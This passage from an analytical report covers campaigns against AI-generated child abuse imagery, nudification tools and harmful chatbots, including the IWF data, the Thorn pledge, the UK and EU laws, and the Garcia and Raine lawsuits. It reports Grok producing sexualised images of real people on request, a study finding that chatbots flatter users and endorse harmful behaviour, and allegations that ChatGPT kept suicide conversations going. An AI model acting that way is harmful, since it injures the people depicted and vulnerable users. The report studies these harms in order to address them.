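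In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an analysis that linked abuse imagery to how developers built image generators. He examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to nearly six billion captioned images. Developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Thiel found 3,226 entries that probably pointed to abuse images, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand. These were a tiny share of the list, and Thiel cautioned that they did not necessarily have a large effect on what the models could produce. But developers could no longer blame misuse entirely on users, because they had chosen the training data. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in 2024 with the IWF's help.

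Thiel's finding gave campaigners for safety by design a concrete example. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, now wants governments to make such safeguards a "non-negotiable standard". She accuses companies that put market share first of creating "vectors for abuse".

### What the figures count

In 2025 IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF's headline figure, a 26,385 percent increase in videos, is correct but reflects the small 2024 number.

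The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warns in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, a summary of the year's data, that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The two-year total is 15,036, so analysts must have confirmed about 7,000 items in 2024, and the number rose by only about 15 percent in 2025. Still images fell from almost 7,000 to fewer than 4,600, but videos increased by more than that. IWF analysts think some offenders switched to video when several freely downloadable video models came out in 2025.

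AI-CSAM is still a small part of the hotline's work. Fewer than one in 600 of the reports the IWF confirmed in 2025 involved realistic AI imagery. The 8,029 items came from 491 reports, up from 193 the year before. The British government explains in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) that a report covers one web page, which may hold a single image or many. The material's severity is a better argument for urgency than its volume. The analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

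NCMEC's figures are far larger, but they count all reports with a link to generative AI, not just those about AI-made images. Such a report can involve an old photograph that a company found in a training set or that a user uploaded to a chatbot. NCMEC's CyberTipline received 4,700 of these reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the total for 2025 was more than a million, and that the great majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had collected to train AI. Amazon did not supply enough detail about where the files came from for police to act on them.

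Developers had promised to make this kind of search, so part of the increase may be due to them keeping that promise.

### Eleven companies sign a pledge

The promise dates from April 2024. The charity Thorn worked with All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, to get AI companies to accept a set of "Safety by Design" principles. Eleven companies had signed by the time of the first annual report: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They accepted three principles:

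- Develop: keep abuse material out of training data, test models for child-safety risks, and make AI-generated content traceable in ways that are hard to defeat.
- Deploy: release models only after evaluating them for child safety, protect them against abusive use, and host other people's models responsibly.
- Maintain: keep harmful tools from spreading through the company's services, pay for research, and remove and report abuse material.

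The signatories also agreed to publish their progress. Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic reported every quarter, and the other eight reported once a year. This makes the pledge stronger than Motorola's landmine promise, which did not include regular public reporting.

The first annual report, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025) in *Safety by Design*, covers April 2024 to April 2025. Thorn's summary of the results, *Safety by Design* (2025), lists hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts to generate harmful content and hundreds of abusive models that platforms removed. Google told Thorn that it found abuse images while preparing training data in 2025 and reported them to NCMEC.

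The companies reported these results themselves, and Thorn did not independently verify them. Companies could answer Thorn's survey, send links to transparency reports they had already published, or do both. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Stability AI sent links. Anthropic and Google also answered questions about training data, but the survey findings on that subject include nothing from Amazon or Microsoft. The findings therefore omit the very large number of suspected images Amazon found in its training data, which would have been most useful there.

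Thorn compared a company's actions with its promises only if the company agreed. It saw no gap in how Civitai and Invoke handled training data, but this means little because neither company trains its own models. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data, although it did not offer models that produce images. Mistral AI would not disclose how accurate its filters were.

The list of signatories also has gaps. It does not include Midjourney, which the IWF names among the popular image generators. It includes Mistral AI but not Black Forest Labs, from which Mistral buys its image generation.

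Thorn found that almost no openly released models carried durable marks of origin, and that companies did not consistently apply the safeguards of their closed products to models that anyone can download. It called model-hosting sites and search engines "untapped chokepoints" because many did not check uploads or remove abusive tools from their results. Thorn also recommended specialised detection tools over general filters for adult content. This advice is probably sound, since general filters are not built to spot child abuse, but Thorn sells such tools.

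### Raids with few laws to rely on

In February 2025 police in 19 countries acted against people linked to a website that sold access to AI-made abuse images. Danish police led the investigation, called Operation Cumberland, and Europol coordinated it. The website's operator, a Danish man, had been in custody since November 2024. By the end of the month police had made 25 arrests and identified 273 suspects. Europol said the images were entirely AI-generated and that the lack of national laws on such material had made the case exceptionally difficult.

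Britain had a smaller legal gap to fill because its law had treated "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs, as indecent images since the 1990s. Campaigners could therefore build on an existing rule against synthetic pictures and ask Parliament to outlaw the tools for making them as well.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one, with up to five years in prison. Tools include programs, electronic files and online services. Directors can be personally liable if they agreed to the offence or knowingly ignored it. A website that stores a user's upload is not liable if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This gives model-hosting sites a legal reason to act on complaints, but not to search for abusive models themselves.

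The Act also extends a ban on manuals for abusing children to cover guides to making AI abuse imagery. The Home Office gives its reasons in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, saying that offenders were adapting ordinary models and selling them for significant profits, and that the IWF had found a web page linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

The same factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". A company that releases a general-purpose model with weak safeguards does not commit the offence, because it did not make the model to generate abuse imagery. The offence therefore does not advance the campaign's main demand, safety by design.

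The law firm Kingsley Napley wrote in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) that the Act received royal assent on 29 April and would take effect on 29 June. But ministers must set a separate start date for the image-generator offence, and the official text still showed none in July.

### Making safety tests legal

Campaigners were asking developers to test their models, but some of those tests could expose the tester to prosecution. In Britain it is a crime to create or possess a child abuse image, so a researcher who asked a model for one would commit that crime if the safeguards failed. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source* explains that this liability kept developers from testing their models and left others to remove images after they were shared. The IWF has legal permission to handle such images, but AI companies had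 no equivalent.

In November 2025 the government proposed a "technology testing defence", which the minister Hanson described to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The defence also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. A minister told the House of Lords that month that the government would authorise particular testers under strict conditions and that Parliament would have to approve the regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The testers could include AI developers and child-protection organisations. Smith has offered the IWF as an independent auditor of models before and after their release.

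This answers the legal objection, but it permits tests without requiring them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) points out that no law obliges a company to test a model for this risk before release or to share the results. A developer that would rather not know can still decline. The IWF would also be an awkward auditor, because some of the companies whose models it might test, including OpenAI, are its members. Publishing the results would reduce that concern.

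### Uneven laws in Europe and the United States

In June 2026 the EU's institutions agreed on a directive on child sexual abuse, which replaces one from 2011. It takes effect only through national laws, so AI-CSAM will remain legal in some member states until their governments pass them. Parliament's negotiating position, which the IWF supported, included a ban similar to Britain's on AI models designed to produce abuse images.

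In the United States the main obstacle is constitutional. Federal law treats an image of an identifiable real child as CSAM even if a computer made it, but prosecutors have to rely on obscenity law when an image is wholly artificial. The Supreme Court ruled in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home. In 1990 it allowed states to ban home possession of abuse images of real children, but in 2002 it struck down a ban on "virtual" abuse images, rejecting the argument that they encourage offenders.

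The case behind these rulings began with a CyberTipline report in October 2023, after Meta found that an Instagram user was sending apparently AI-made abuse images to a child. Prosecutors charged a software engineer with producing, distributing and possessing such images and with sending them to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no real child and could not be linked to one. On 25 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge and left the other three charges in place. Judge Lee (2026), in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, wrote that the court had concerns about where the older cases drew the line but was "not free to redraw" it.

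American courts therefore treat the campaign's two arguments differently. They accept the argument about recognisable children because the law already protects those children. The argument that all such images encourage abuse does not justify punishing someone for keeping wholly artificial ones at home, at least in the three midwestern states under that court. Because of the prosecutors' concession, the judges did not have to decide whether it matters that a model was trained on photographs of real abuse.

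States have moved faster than Congress. By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, more than half of them enacted in 2024 or 2025. State bans on private possession may face the same constitutional objection. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation noted that no federal law explicitly banned image generators made for abuse. A Senate bill, the STOP CSAM Act, would increase the liability of platforms that host or promote abuse material.

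### OpenAI helps to write the demands

In most of the earlier cases, campaigners drafted a demand and companies accepted, refused or ignored it. In April 2026 OpenAI drafted one itself. Its announcement, *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, says the company incorporated feedback from NCMEC, Thorn and the Attorney General Alliance, a network of state prosecutors. The blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), opens with endorsements from NCMEC's president and two attorneys general. OpenAI is also the industry co-chair of the Alliance's AI task force, where it serves alongside officials who have the power to sue it.

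The proposals fall into two groups, depending on whether they would become law.

| Proposal | Whom it affects | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI-made and digitally altered abuse images in every state | Offenders | Law |
| Make attempts a crime, including prompts that a model refuses | Offenders | Law |
| Protect good-faith detection, reporting and safety testing from prosecution | Companies, which gain legal cover | Law |
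| Send fuller reports to the CyberTipline and combine duplicates | Companies, which take on work | Best practice |
| Detect and refuse abusive requests, with human review of serious cases | Companies, which take on work | Best practice |

OpenAI wants binding law for offenders and legal protection for companies, but companies' own duties would stay voluntary. The blueprint does not include a duty to test models before release, the measure the IWF most wants. The two attorneys general who endorsed it, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Derek Brown of Utah, seem to have noticed these gaps. They wrote that any voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and on whether the industry is willing to "be held accountable against them".

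Still, the proposals are not simply self-serving. Thorn also wants legal protection for testing, and the advice on reports responds to the complaint, documented at Stanford in 2024, that police could not tell which CyberTipline reports were urgent. Gilmore and colleagues' distinction between advising on how to carry out a rule and deciding the rule itself also applies here. OpenAI knows a great deal about writing useful reports, and its advice there is welcome. But it has an obvious interest in whether testing should be compulsory, and the charities that endorsed the blueprint now have to press for compulsory testing separately.

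On 16 November 2026, OpenAI also released a classifier that the coalition can use to look for abuse images, including new ones, as announced in its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is free to organisations that OpenAI has vetted, and NCMEC helped to train and evaluate it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it gives a separate signal when an image may be AI-generated, which could help police decide which cases involve a child in immediate danger.

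OpenAI estimates that the tool flags 48 percent fewer uploaded images than OpenAI's previous one while finding about the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image is about twice as likely to be abusive. Fewer false flags matter for innocent users such as the father whom Google reported over a medical photograph. But results from early partners vary, and people still need to check what the classifier finds. At fal, which runs image and video models for other companies, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban.

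ChatGPT will now also interrupt users who look for abuse material, warn them, direct them to help and pause their access for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, OpenAI may close the account or report the user to the authorities. Specialists in preventing abuse, including Britain's Lucy Faithfull Foundation, advised on the design. OpenAI had asked states in its blueprint to make such attempts a crime, but its own first response is a warning. That may well prevent more abuse than prosecuting everyone who types a prompt, but it lets a private company decide when to report a suspected offender to the police.

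On the five-stage scale, this campaign reached "declared position" with the 2024 pledge and "changed procedure" when companies began to filter training data and report what they found. It reached "adopted rule" for offenders, through Britain's Act and the laws of most American states. No rule in either country yet requires developers to test their models for this risk. Most of the evidence that developers now build models differently comes from the developers themselves, so "changed behaviour" remains unconfirmed.

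## Nudification tools: from scandal to prohibition

Laws against AI-CSAM protect children but mostly do not regulate developers. Nudification tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexual image without consent, are mostly used on women, and for years few laws covered their sellers. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. An EU ban that took effect eleven months later covers apps built for nudification and general AI systems that lack reasonable safeguards.

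### School cases and a first American law

In September 2023 more than twenty girls in Almendralejo, in western Spain, learned that boys they knew had made and shared fake nude pictures of them. Their mothers went to the press. The next month similar pictures appeared at schools in Texas and New Jersey, and two of the girls pictured, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, began to campaign under their own names. Berry was 14. Her family spent months trying to get the pictures off Snapchat, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened.

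*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav et al., 2026) cites a tally of nearly 90 affected schools in 28 countries, with at least 600 victims, since 2023. The tally includes only reported cases, so the real numbers must be higher.

Meanwhile, researchers and journalists looked at the businesses behind the pictures. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 nudification services in one month of 2023. In January 2025 the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis found that one app had run about 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in two weeks. These findings made it harder to treat the problem as one of badly behaved teenagers, because large companies were selling advertising, hosting and distribution to the tools' makers.

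The first national law to come out of this in the United States, the Take It Down Act, targets the images rather than the tools that make them. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced it in 2024 with Berry and Mani beside them, Melania Trump backed it, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid report.

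The removal duty addressed a failure to act on reports of non-consensual sexual images. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier audit in which researchers reported such images to X. X removed none of them in three weeks, but quickly removed images reported as copyright violations.

Meta, Snap and TikTok supported the Act. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that had campaigned for such criminal laws for a decade, welcomed the new offense but warned that people could abuse the takedown rule to remove lawful speech. Trump told Congress that he would use the law himself.

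### Eleven days of Grok

xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature in late December 2025. Unlike earlier nudification tools, Grok had a public account on X and answered there, so the request, the image and its publication all took place in one thread, sometimes under the victim's own post. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged.

Because the images were public, outsiders could count them within weeks. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. There are two estimates of how many were sexual:

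| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with staff checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| Counted as sexualised | Sexual images of women | Men, women or children in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid |
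| Share | At least 41 percent | 65 percent |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The CCDH, a British non-profit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, used the wider definition, which explains at least part of the gap. Neither method could establish whether the person shown had agreed or, in some cases, whether the person existed.

The most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days, is an estimate that the CCDH scaled up from 101 images in its sample. Sampling error alone puts the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and even the lower end would be appalling. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but it is not a minimum, and the CCDH's definition is wider than the legal one.

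### What X changed, and when

Governments moved unusually fast. On 2 January, after two French members of parliament complained, Paris prosecutors added the images to an existing investigation of X, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok (The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*). Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California's attorney general and the European Commission opened investigations the same month. In the United States, 28 advocacy groups asked Apple and Google to drop X and Grok from their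 app stores, but neither company did.

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's public account to paying users, which sharply cut the number of images. On 14 January, it said the account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. The second change came after the first national blocks and Ofcom's announcement, which suggests, but does not prove, that X was responding to governments.

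Fontana and colleagues then tested how well the restrictions worked. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected two million public Grok conversations and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had made an image. A vision model flagged 2,643 suspicious cases, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them, about 3 percent of the image conversations, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok had complied. These cases continued throughout the period.

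The fall from 41 or 65 percent to 3 percent is probably real, but its size is unknown because Fontana and colleagues left out images of invented people and counted conversations instead of images. They also could not prove that the people pictured had not consented, although in all but 57 cases the user referred to the person as someone else. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have removed many of them by suspending a few accounts.

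The evidence is worse outside X's public threads. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

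### How the ban entered the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to simplify it and delay some of its duties, but the proposal contained no ban on nudification. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* quotes the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, as having "made sure this issue was brought into" the law. He has an obvious interest in claiming credit, and others could claim some too. Among the member states, Belgium's digital minister, Vanessa Matz, backed what officials called the "Grok amendment" (The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026)). By March both Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, wanted a ban. They agreed on a text on 7 May, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

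The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) marks the date from which companies have had to comply, 2 December. The ban concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers CSAM. For companies that offer AI systems in the EU, it works in two ways:

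1. Nobody may offer a system whose intended purpose is to produce this material.
2. Nobody may offer any other system if it predictably and repeatedly produces such material without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

People and companies that use an AI system break the ban only if they use it in order to make such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

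The second rule matters most to developers. It comes close to the safety by design that child-protection groups had asked for, which Britain's new offence against image generators left out. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning training data, teaching models to refuse and filtering their output. It treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. A developer may still build a model that is technically able to make nude images. Because of the wording on significant modification, a developer may well escape liability for what others do with a model they have downloaded and altered.

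The ban also does not cover partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts. Many of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry would therefore be lawful under the AI Act, though other laws may forbid them. Some of the CCDH's three million images must fall outside the ban, but nobody has counted how many.

The Commission enforces the ban where an AI system is built into a very large platform, as Grok is in X. The regulation directs it to look first at the risk assessments that such platforms must already make under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". The Commission's DSA investigation of X, opened in January, still has no outcome. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only the will to enforce existing law. The question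 is fair, but the ban also covers small nudification websites, to which the DSA does not apply.

National authorities are responsible for enforcing the ban on small websites, but some are not ready, and it is too early to expect fines. A week before the ban applied, 81 MEPs warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce it, and Belgium's parliament had not yet set a date to vote on one.

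### American and British law compared

| | EU ban | Take It Down Act | British law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Those who offer the AI system | Those who publish the image, and platforms that host it | Those who make or share the image, and platforms that host it |
| Duty on companies | Do not sell tools made for this, and put safeguards in other systems | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid report | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content |
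| What it misses | Pictures that show no intimate parts | The maker of the tool | Some chatbots used in private |

The last gap limited Ofcom early in 2026, when it said the law's treatment of chatbots kept it from investigating images people made with Grok's separate service. It could examine only what happened on X. Ministers promised to outlaw the nudification tools themselves through the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. Ofcom's most recent warning to X, in October, was about hate and terrorist content (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

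Officials have used older laws to fill the gap in US law. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under state law on unfair competition. By the following summer, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible in California. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, into which Musk had merged xAI early that year, over Grok. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company over Grok. Virginia alleges under its consumer protection law that SpaceX, X and xAI misled people about Grok's safeguards, and it seeks up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).

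With millions of images, such sums could add up. Clubic reports that before its stock market listing, SpaceX estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

### App stores, advertisers and payment firms

Most makers of nudification tools are small and hard to find, so campaigners also targeted the companies those makers rely on. The results depended heavily on how much each maker had to lose.

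App stores removed nudification apps in response to publicity. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported more than 100 such apps in Apple's and Google's stores, and the companies removed dozens. Both already had rules against these apps but had not enforced them until an outside group searched for violations. Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind one heavily advertised app in June 2025, after journalists had documented its advertisements for months. Advertising continued elsewhere, and over five and a half months of 2025 Medeiros and colleagues found links on Reddit to 54 commercial nudification apps.

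Payment firms had more effect on Civitai, a site where people share image models and one of the signatories of the 2024 child-safety pledge. In May 2025, under pressure from its card processors, Civitai banned models made to depict real people. Medeiros and colleagues cite the ban as proof that a host can act effectively. But the card processor left anyway, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency. If the processor had stayed, other sites would have had a clearer reason to copy the ban.

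That same month MrDeepfakes, the best-known forum for fake pornography of real people, closed after a service provider cut it off. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used these events to test whether the activity stopped or moved. For three other forums, it used the ordinary pornography sections to predict how much fake material users would have posted without these events. On all three, posting of fake material rose above the prediction and stayed there.

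This is the best evidence of displacement, but it has two weaknesses. First, AI image tools were improving throughout 2025, which would increase fakes but not ordinary pornography, and on one forum the rise began before either event. Second, the data end in September 2025, eight months before platforms had to obey the removal rule. The study therefore shows that the threat of a law and the loss of one site did not reduce the total, but not that enforcement would fail.

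Medeiros and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Many people on the forums they studied knew about the new laws and were unconcerned, and files that one host removed turned up on another. More than half of the users who went from requesting images to making them received guidance from more experienced members. Those members are volunteers, so payment firms cannot cut them off. Pressure on chokepoints therefore seems to work best against commercial apps aimed at casual users, including schoolchildren. That pressure is still useful, because a boy who has to search for an obscure forum may not bother.

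### Why this ban came so quickly

The nudification ban went from scandal to agreed text in about four months. The Commission proposed its child sexual abuse regulation in 2022 and governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, but neither process has produced a binding rule.

Keck and Sikkink's conditions, bodily harm to vulnerable victims and a short causal chain, partly explain this. The harm to women's dignity and safety was just as obvious in 2023, but the causal chain then ran through an anonymous app, an advertiser, a store and a teenager. With Grok, one group of companies made the model, ran the platform and published the images, and its owner had joked about the feature in public.

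Some legislators were victims themselves, which gave them a more personal reason to act than most have when voting on facial recognition or frontier AI. Greens/EFA's *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a call signed by 119 MEPs, cites sexualised deepfakes of 147 European politicians, 138 of them women. Lena Schilling, one of the call's two initiators, is among those targeted. She comes from Austria, one of the countries without an enforcement framework. In October, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, said deepfake pornography sites had targeted 60 MEPs (The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026)).

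The ban also moved quickly because it did not need a separate proposal. A law was already under negotiation, and governments and companies wanted the delays it contained in place before August. Most large developers already refused requests for such images, so they had little to lose by accepting the ban. The EU had also agreed in 2024 that every member state must make sharing sexual deepfakes a crime by 2027, so campaigners could add a rule about tools to an existing one about images. They would find it hard to win a rule this quickly if it cost the whole industry money.

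On the five-stage scale, the campaign reached "adopted rule" in the EU, and in the United States for publishers and platforms. It partly reached "changed behaviour", since X restricted Grok's public account and outsiders could measure both the restriction and its failures. For the smaller tools, the evidence so far suggests that they lost some customers and often moved elsewhere.

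## Chatbots and minors: parents, prosecutors and product liability

A fake nude picture obviously injures the person in it, but any harm a companion chatbot does to a child comes through conversation, and American law protects most speech. Companion chatbots are AI systems that reply in a humanlike way, remember what users have told them and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI, for instance, lets people talk to invented characters. Many teenagers also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. UNICEF (2026) estimated from data on ten countries that at least 20 million children had used AI and more than 2 million had asked it for advice about things that worried them.

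Since 2024, parents of teenagers who died by suicide, together with children's organisations and state prosecutors, have argued that chatbots are defective products. They want companies to be liable for dangerous chatbots, as carmakers are for dangerous cars.

### Suing over the design

Parents had sued over harmful words before and lost. In the 1980s a California court threw out a suit that blamed a rock song for a teenager's suicide, because the First Amendment protected the song. Section 230 also shields websites from most claims over what their users post. But in 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, which they said had encouraged their sons to speed before a fatal crash. Section 230 did not apply because their complaint was about how Snap had designed its product.

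That year Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had represented asbestos victims, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which sued social networks on this theory and later sued chatbot companies. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless. The theory also focuses on decisions a company makes before any conversation starts, such as whether to check ages or whether the software should stop when a child talks about suicide.

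Children's organisations made the same argument outside court. In May 2025 more than 50 American groups from across the political spectrum signed a declaration on AI and children's safety, as Lucas (2025) reported in *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates films, apps and games for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use AI companions.

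Some research supports the claim that the fault lies in the design. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), cites a Stanford study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In the study, chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. Users also trusted the flattering systems more and wanted to keep using them, so a company that removed the fault might lose business. But the study looked at how people handle personal conflicts and does not show that a chatbot can cause a suicide.

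### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Her lawyers stressed that the service had few if any ways to protect him or alert an adult, and that its bots posed as friends, romantic partners and a psychotherapist, according to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026).

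Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the bots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she declined to hold at that stage that they are. She let the product liability claims proceed over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not over ideas the characters expressed.

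That distinction will be hard to maintain in later cases. A missing age check is clearly a matter of design, but a bot's flattery or claim to be human exists only in its words. The ruling also came from one trial judge early in the case. No jury or appeals court reviewed it, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The judge dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

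The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, but the terms were not immediately available, ABC 17 News reported. Nothing suggests that these settlements forced the companies to publish their files, as the 1998 tobacco settlements did. The free-speech question also remains open. In October 2026 a widow was still arguing in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband.

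Character.AI changed its product long before it settled. It added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline when Garcia sued, and later a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s within a month. It said it was responding to questions from regulators, safety experts and parents, and two senators had introduced a bill for such a ban the day before. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, so the ban affected its business less than the headlines implied. The ban's effectiveness depends on how reliably the company can identify children who lie about their age.

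### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The case had broader implications because ChatGPT is a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, and Adam had first used it for homework. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* begins with strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, followed by claims of negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death.

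According to Fortune (2025), the family mainly alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised the family's lawyers, describes the chat records in its *Litigation Case Study*. It says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did and kept asking follow-up questions while the system's self-harm flags on the account rose tenfold.

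OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's account and the Raines' can both be true, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a hotline and still continue the conversation, and the Raines say ChatGPT should have stopped.

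Causation is harder to establish. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Some of them would be in danger even if they didn't use ChatGPT, so a jury would have to decide what difference ChatGPT made in one boy's case.

*Raine v. OpenAI* was still pending in March 2026, according to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the case. In October 2026, the legal non-profit Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

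OpenAI also changed its product before a verdict. It introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, and it now automatically assigns that version to anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software judges to be under 18. Users cannot turn the protections off, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Lawsuits take years to finish, but the threat of what a jury might hear seems to have led both companies to change their products within months.

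### What the attorneys general threatened and obtained

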